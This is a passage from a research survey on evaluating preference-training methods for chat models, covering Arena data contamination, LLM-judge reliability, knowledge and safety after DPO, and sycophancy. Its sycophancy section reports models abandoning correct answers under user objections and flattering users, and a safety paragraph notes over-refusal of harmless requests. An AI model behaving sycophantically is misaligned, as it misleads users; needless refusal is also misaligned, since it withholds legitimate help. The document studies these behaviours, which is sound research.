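Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested how much a model's Arena-Hard score depends on data from Chatbot Arena. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command models three times, changing only the share of Arena data. The rest was Cohere's own mixture of instruction, multilingual, mathematics and coding data. Each run had about 1,300 steps of 128 examples. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

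| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | Relative gain | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112.3% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain is 26.4 percentage points, and most of it came from the first 30% of Arena data.

Singh and colleagues presented this as evidence that companies with more Arena data can overfit to Chatbot Arena. Arena replied that the experiment doesn't support a claim about Chatbot Arena because it used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes. Arena is right that the experiment didn't measure human votes, but the use of Arena-Hard makes the result more relevant to papers on training methods, which report that benchmark. Changing the data mixture moved the score by 26 points, while SimPO's lead over DPO was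 at most 7.5 points in the original experiment, which used a different judge and baseline.

It's less clear why the score rose. Some test prompts may have been in the training data, since Chatbot Arena users repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% when they counted prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95. They call Arena-Hard held out, but they don't explain in their description of the experiment how they kept its prompts out of the training data. Still, that rate of repetition seems too low to explain a doubled win rate.

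The Arena data may simply have been better for training a chatbot than the data it replaced. MMLU scores can't rule this out, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure how well a model answers open questions. A chat benchmark with prompts from another source would have been a better control.

Guo and colleagues found no such advantage from using Arena prompts for DPO. They trained two instruct models on three selections of prompts from Chatbot Arena Conversations and three from UltraFeedback. The Arena prompts gave the higher Arena-Hard score in only two of six comparisons. With the best selection from each dataset, Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.0 with Arena prompts and 32.2 with UltraFeedback, while Mistral 7B scored 20.4 and 19.6.

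In that experiment, the models wrote their own answers and a reward model ranked them, so only the prompts came from Chatbot Arena. By contrast, the Cohere model started without chat training and also had answers to imitate. This suggests a paper using the SimPO setup would gain much less from Arena prompts than *The Leaderboard Illusion* might lead readers to expect.

### Adaptation or an unfair advantage

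A company that expects questions like those on Chatbot Arena has good reason to train on similar ones. Removing WildChat from Tülu 3's SFT data lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 7.5, while the average over all tests fell by only 1.2 points. The model apparently learned from WildChat's real conversations how to answer everyday requests, which is what AlpacaEval is supposed to measure. Copied prompts probably don't explain the drop, because WildChat wasn't among the datasets in which Lambert and colleagues found more than 5% of AlpacaEval.

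Training on prompts similar to the test prompts can invalidate a comparison between methods. If a new method uses WildChat and the DPO baseline doesn't, a five-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 may come entirely from the data. Training on identical or reworded test prompts is harder to defend in any comparison, because the score no longer measures how the model handles new requests. Developers can also raise a model's Arena score without training on Arena prompts, for example by using them to decide how much coding data to include. Searching the training data for copied text can't detect this.

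If every method trains on the same data, they all have the same opportunity to benefit from leaked prompts, and their order may stay the same. But they may not benefit equally. Suppose 10% of the test prompts are in the training data:

| | Win rate on new prompts | Win rate on leaked prompts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 40% | 50% | 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 41.0% |
| Method B | 39% | 70% | 0.9 × 39 + 0.1 × 70 = 42.1% |

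Method B wins overall although it is worse on new prompts. This could happen if B fits the training data more closely, for example because it makes an extra pass over the data or uses a smaller $\beta$.

Researchers can check for this by scoring the leaked and new prompts separately and seeing whether B's lead over A is larger on the leaked ones. They compare leads rather than raw scores because the leaked prompts may be easier. Splitting the prompts makes the scores less precise, since only 431 AlpacaEval instructions would remain without the 374 found in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The check can also miss an advantage that spreads to the rest of the benchmark, as happened in the MuSR experiment. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second test of the same skill from a different source, one on which the model scores well above chance.

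### Fresh and private prompts

New prompts are the most direct remedy, as new constraint types are for IFEval, and selecting them is cheap. Li and colleagues estimate that filtering 200,000 prompts costs about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo or $45 with Llama 3 70B. The filters also worked on WildChat, where the resulting benchmark, Wild-Hard-Auto, had 88.6% agreement with human votes, compared with 36.4% for 250 random WildChat prompts. But Wild-Hard-Auto would be a poor test for Tülu 3, which was trained on 100,000 WildChat prompts.

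Recent prompts aren't necessarily new, since users repeat questions on Chatbot Arena. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), LMSYS describes a script for removing duplicates and asks users for more unusual prompts to reduce contamination. A new test set therefore needs the same searches for overlap with training prompts as an old one, and once it is public, other developers can train on it.

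Keeping the test prompts private prevents overlap with the training prompts, but other teams then can't reproduce the scores or check the prompts for bias towards one method. The prompts also stop being fully private when researchers send them to a company's model for answers or judging. Scores on a new set aren't comparable with published ones, so the researchers have to rerun the SFT model and every rival method. A private set is probably best used as a second test alongside AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, with the same models and judge on both. If a method leads by five points on the public prompts but not at all on the private ones, overlap is one possible cause, and publishing the private prompts with the paper lets other researchers look for other causes.

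## What a higher score says about safety, knowledge and human preference

If a method's lead over DPO exceeds the noise, holds with a second judge and doesn't come from leaked prompts, the judges do prefer its answers on those prompts. Papers often claim more. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found abstracts that claimed less harm, better reasoning or more accurate answers when the evidence came mainly from judge scores. Four of the ten preference-optimisation papers they classified had only LLM-judge results in the main text.

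### The argument for win rates

The designers of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard defended their win rates by showing that they ranked models much as Chatbot Arena's voters did. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a more general argument. A comparison involves a prompt $x$, the tested model's answer $y$, a baseline answer $y_0$, and the probability $p(y\succ y_0\mid x)$ that the rater prefers $y$. They require two things of a score:

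- **Preference:** with one prompt and one possible answer from each model, the score must rise with the probability that the rater prefers the tested model's answer.
- **Frequency:** prompts and answers must count in proportion to how often they occur. If a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the score for A plus 0.3 times the score for B.

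They prove that the only scores that meet both conditions have the form

$$\text{score}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,y_0}\big[h\big(p(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Reward accuracy breaks the frequency condition because it covers pairs of answers that the trained model may never write. So does DPO's loss, which can fall while the model shifts towards bad answers that the dataset doesn't contain.

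AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate has the required form. Arena-Hard's score doesn't, because pooling weighted wins and losses gives some prompts more influence than others. The length-controlled win rate doesn't either, because it estimates what the verdicts would be if the model's answers had a different length. The correction can still be worth using, but the case for it rests on the view that length shouldn't count, which comes from outside the preference data.

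A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, and whoever runs the test chooses the prompts, baseline and judge. If the judge prefers confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, a model that gives confident wrong answers can score higher. The win rate is therefore a good measure of that judge's preferences, but it can't show whether the answers are true or safe.

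A win rate also measures a training run more directly than a training method. Zhang and Ranganath compared variants of RLHF on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The same judge model labelled the preference pairs and scored the results. In theory, using the judge's exact preferences or a weaker KL penalty should have raised the win rate, but neither did reliably. A run's training loss predicted its win rate much better than either of these choices. A method can therefore lose because the optimisation went badly, even if its objective is sound.

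### Agreement with human votes among similar models

In August 2026, Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges against votes from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena now calls itself. They took the 20 models with the most votes, sampled 100 English prompts for each, and had the judges compare the same answers. They measured agreement on single prompts with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These are some of the results. The 95% intervals for kappa extend at most 0.04 either side, while those for the rank correlations are much wider:

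| Judge | Kappa | Rank correlation with human votes (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.78 (0.47–0.92) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 | 0.75 (0.39–0.91) |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.08 | 0.48 (0.03–0.80) |

If there are no ties and each side wins half the time, a kappa of 0.17 means 58.5% agreement. When the researchers judged 200 prompts themselves, their kappa with the original voters was only slightly higher, at 0.2. (The paper says the judges did better than this, but all the kappas in its table are lower.) Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the votes, which are a matter of taste when both answers are good.

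The rank correlations are well below the 0.94 to 0.98 that AlpacaEval's designers reported in 2024, but this doesn't mean that judges have got worse. Suppose a judge's score for each model equals the human score plus an independent error. If the human scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ across models and the errors have a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, the correlation is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

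With an error of 5 points, the same judge gets very different correlations depending on the models:

| Spread of the models' scores ($\tau$) | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 20 points | 0.97 |
| 5 points | 0.71 |
| 2 points | 0.37 |

The early tests included both weak and strong models, while the 20 models here are all fairly strong. Variants of DPO trained on the same data are often even closer in quality, so a correlation of 0.98 over a whole leaderboard is very weak evidence that people would rank those variants as the judge does. The judge may make more similar errors on such similar models, which would make its ranking of them more reliable, but a leaderboard can't show whether this happens.

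The researchers also used judges' verdicts to estimate Elo ratings, the scale on which LMArena ranks models. With their best judging setup, the estimates differed from ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. A 54-point gap between two models corresponds to a 57.7% win rate for the higher-rated one.

Studies like this one test convergent validity, meaning whether a score correlates with another accepted measure of the same thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that this evidence is only as good as the accepted measure. Researchers often define criteria such as fluency differently or not at all, and uncertainty among human raters can make a judge's correlation with their ratings look too high. A score also needs discriminant validity, meaning it doesn't respond mainly to something else, and predictive validity, meaning it predicts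 outcomes people care about.

Even human votes are only loosely related to scores on tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues compared Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, with two such test suites, LiveBench and HELM, for eight leading models in 2024. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. Eight models are too few for precise figures (the 95% interval for 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9), but it would be unsurprising if people's preferences were partly separate from a model's knowledge.

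### What a judge's verdict depends on

Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated each answer on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They then calculated how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
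| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

They conclude that judges put style ahead of facts and safety. But the correlation doesn't show which rating influenced which. A judge that finds an answer better overall may also rate its style higher. "Style" here meant varied, friendly writing without needless lists, which is different from the markdown that style control removes.

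An experiment with altered answers is more convincing. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their highest-scoring model, introduced one kind of flaw into all of them, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact reversed | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

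In one answer about preparing data for a chatbot, for example, the altered version advised formatting the data inconsistently. The two changes differed in size, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error took up one sentence. Still, a user who follows wrong advice is worse off than one who gets good advice rudely, and a model could become much less accurate while its score on this benchmark fell only slightly. A stronger judge might catch more of the errors.

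Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked at individual verdicts instead of scores for whole models. They fitted a regression that predicts a judge's overall verdict from its ratings on the five criteria, and calculated the share of the variance that the ratings don't explain:

| Judge | Unexplained share |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
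| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The paper treats a high share of unexplained variance as a failure to follow the rubric. But even a judge that followed the instructions perfectly would leave some variance unexplained, because the regression uses the same weights for every prompt. The instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the prompt's domain, and safety matters a lot in an answer about medicines but hardly at all in one about sorting a list. The code also recorded unreadable ratings as "no preference", which could inflate the figures for judges that often broke the format. These two effects might explain GPT-4o mini's 26%, but 90% is hard to explain unless the judge largely ignored its own ratings.

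After Arena-Hard's scoring turned the verdicts into one number per model, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. The paper argues that the scoring hides uncertainty. But averaging over 500 prompts is meant to remove random variation, so this is a problem only if the judge departs from the rubric in a way that consistently favours certain models. The averaging also helps explain the 0.999 for style, which came from scores for whole models.

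### Knowledge and safety after preference training

To measure what judges might miss, Feuer and colleagues had combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench in 2024. Ground truth replaces the judge's opinion in all 152,380 questions. The tests cover world knowledge (including mathematics and reasoning), instruction following and safety. They scored Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned on three datasets, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback:

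| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Training with DPO on Magpie, a dataset generated by a chat model, more than doubled the Arena-Hard score. Safety rose by 5.0 points, with a 95% margin of about 0.3, and world knowledge fell by 1.8, with a margin of about 0.5. Nobody could have predicted either change from the Arena-Hard score. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of about 3.5 points.

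The safety score needs careful interpretation because it gives larger tests more weight. BBQ, a test of social bias, makes up 45% of the safety questions, so an 11-point gain on BBQ alone would raise the total by 5 points. The UltraChat row is also doubtful. An appendix lists the same models with an Arena-Hard score of 4.36 before DPO and a safety score of 46.8 after it, which would mean that safety fell.

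The appendix compares five preference methods on the UltraChat model. IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score (15.7) and the lowest world knowledge score (21.3). ORPO had the highest knowledge score (23.6), but it scored only 11.5 on Arena-Hard and lowered safety by almost 5 points. Across the five methods, the rank correlation between Arena-Hard and knowledge is −0.9. These results come from one base model and one preference dataset, a setup many papers copied in 2024, so they don't describe preference training in general.

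*Olmo 3* shows how different the result can be with other data. Its preference pairs cover mathematics, science and code as well as chat, and stronger models wrote most of the winning answers. These are the scores of a development model before and after DPO:

| Test | What it covers | SFT | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 56.2 | 67.3 |
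| AGIEval | Exams written for people | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 44.2 | 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 29.9 | 32.1 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 66.3 | 68.1 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| IFEval | Verifiable constraints | 82.1 | 79.3 |

Knowledge scores rose here, and only HumanEval and IFEval scores fell. AlpacaEval 2 results alone would not have shown the large gain in mathematics or the drop in following constraints.

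The Olmo team also trained ten other DPO models on different mixtures of prompts. AlpacaEval 2 and HumanEval rank all eleven in the same order, probably because the weaker mixtures damaged both abilities. But the SFT model has a lower AlpacaEval 2 score and a higher HumanEval score than any of them. So even when a judge score tracks another ability across similar training runs, it can be a poor guide to how DPO changed that ability.

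Preference training can also leave knowledge almost unchanged. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) tested three small models before and after DPO and ORPO. Llama 2 7B scored 46.90 on MMLU before training, 46.88 after DPO and 46.89 after ORPO. Mistral 7B lost at most 0.4 points on MMLU and 0.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Differences as small as Llama's may mean that the training barely changed the model, so these scores are most useful alongside a measure of what the training was meant to improve.

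A few papers on new methods report safety alongside the usual benchmarks. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) gives the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rates harmless. SimPO beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups, by 1.3 to 7.9 points, and its share of harmless answers was 0.1 to 1.5 points higher. However, a model that refuses every request would get a perfect harmlessness score. XSTest checks for this with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

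The choice of judge matters for safety too. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used DPO to train agents for safety, for helpfulness, or for one and then the other. Its evaluators were GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 32B, and each model was always scored by the evaluator that had not supplied its training data. Each model got separate safety and helpfulness scores on 72 held-out tasks, averaged over three seeds and both evaluators. The separate scores can show whether later helpfulness training undoes earlier safety training, which a single win rate would hide.

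### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. Many researchers blame preference training, because raters often like agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for example, proposes a change to training that stops agreement from increasing. But three studies from the second half of 2026 traced sycophancy through the training stages of open models and reached different conclusions.

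In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues asked models 1,000 MMLU questions that every model could answer, then objected to the correct answer in one of 11 ways. Olmo 3 7B gave in to the objection 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO raised the rate at least as much as DPO.

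The cause appears to be which models wrote the pairs. For half of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the winning answers and Qwen3 0.6B the losing ones, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on pairs of this kind raised the rate of giving in to 35%, while swapping the winners and losers lowered it to 0.6%. Reading the data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and none shows a model wrongly giving in.

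Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three broader tests. SycEval challenges correct answers to mathematics and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, the Perez test measures agreement with a user's opinions, and ELEPHANT measures flattery and excessive validation in personal advice. These are the scores before and after preference training, where higher means more sycophantic:

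| Model | SycEval | Perez | ELEPHANT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is already present after SFT. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. All three of Olmo 3's scores rose, and Blank and colleagues also found that Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly reduced how often the model gave in. But when they retrained Tülu 3 on pairs made from the two Qwen models, it gave in more than twice as often.

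*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the remaining disagreement. It measures how firmly a model holds an answer separately from how far a user's claim moves the model. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1.0 in log-odds and a user's wrong suggestion moves the model by 1.5, so its answer changes. If training increases the lead to 2.5 and the suggestion still moves the model by 1.5, the answer stays the same. The model then looks less sycophantic, although the suggestion influences it just as much.

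Across 13 checkpoints from five model families, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models rarely dropped a correct answer after a plain objection, but every later checkpoint did so more often than its base model at the same level of certainty. Papers reporting that a method reduces sycophancy therefore need to specify which of these two behaviors it reduces.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard can't measure whether a model gives in when a user disputes its answer, because their prompts have only one turn. MT-Bench has a second turn, but its follow-ups were written in advance, so they can't be tailored to dispute the answer a model gives. None of the nine tests in the Olmo 3 table would have shown the rise from 12% to 32% either.

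### Which tests to report with a win rate

The right tests depend on what a paper claims:

| Claim | Tests to add | Evidence against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People prefer the answers | Blind human comparisons of the two models, on prompts like those of the intended users | The judge's gain doesn't appear in human votes |
| The model keeps its knowledge and reasoning | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, before and after training | Scores fall by more than the margin of error |
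| The answers are more truthful | Factual questions with known answers, some open-ended, and a measure of confidence | Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't |
| The model is safer | Harmful requests, such as those in StrongREJECT, plus XSTest | The model also refuses more harmless requests |
| The model follows instructions better | IFEval, IFBench and a quality rating of the same answers | The gain disappears on new constraints, or the answers get worse |
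| The model is less sycophantic | False claims in the prompt, and objections to correct answers | The model gives in more often on answers it held equally firmly |

A claim that a model is "better aligned" needs support from most of these measures. Feuer and colleagues propose calling a model "better aligned" only if it is significantly better at knowledge, instruction following and safety. None of the five preference methods they compared met this strict standard. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) would add the diversity of a model's answers and how well its training generalises.

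All the scores have to come from the same trained model. If researchers pick the best run separately for each benchmark, they can report a high win rate from one run and intact knowledge from another, although no single model has both. A claim that nothing got worse also needs a test precise enough to detect a loss. SOS-Bench's instruction-following score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it can't rule out a 2-point drop.

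Najafi and Fyshe found a good way to show the trade-off. They plotted AlpacaEval 2 win rates against average accuracy on ten knowledge and reasoning tests, after each of five passes over the data and for several values of $\beta$. *Olmo 3* found that the best amount of preference training differs between tasks, so a single checkpoint can make a method look better because it trained for longer. A method has a real advantage on those tests if its win rate is higher at the same accuracy, but if two methods follow the same curve, the one with the higher win rate is only further along it.
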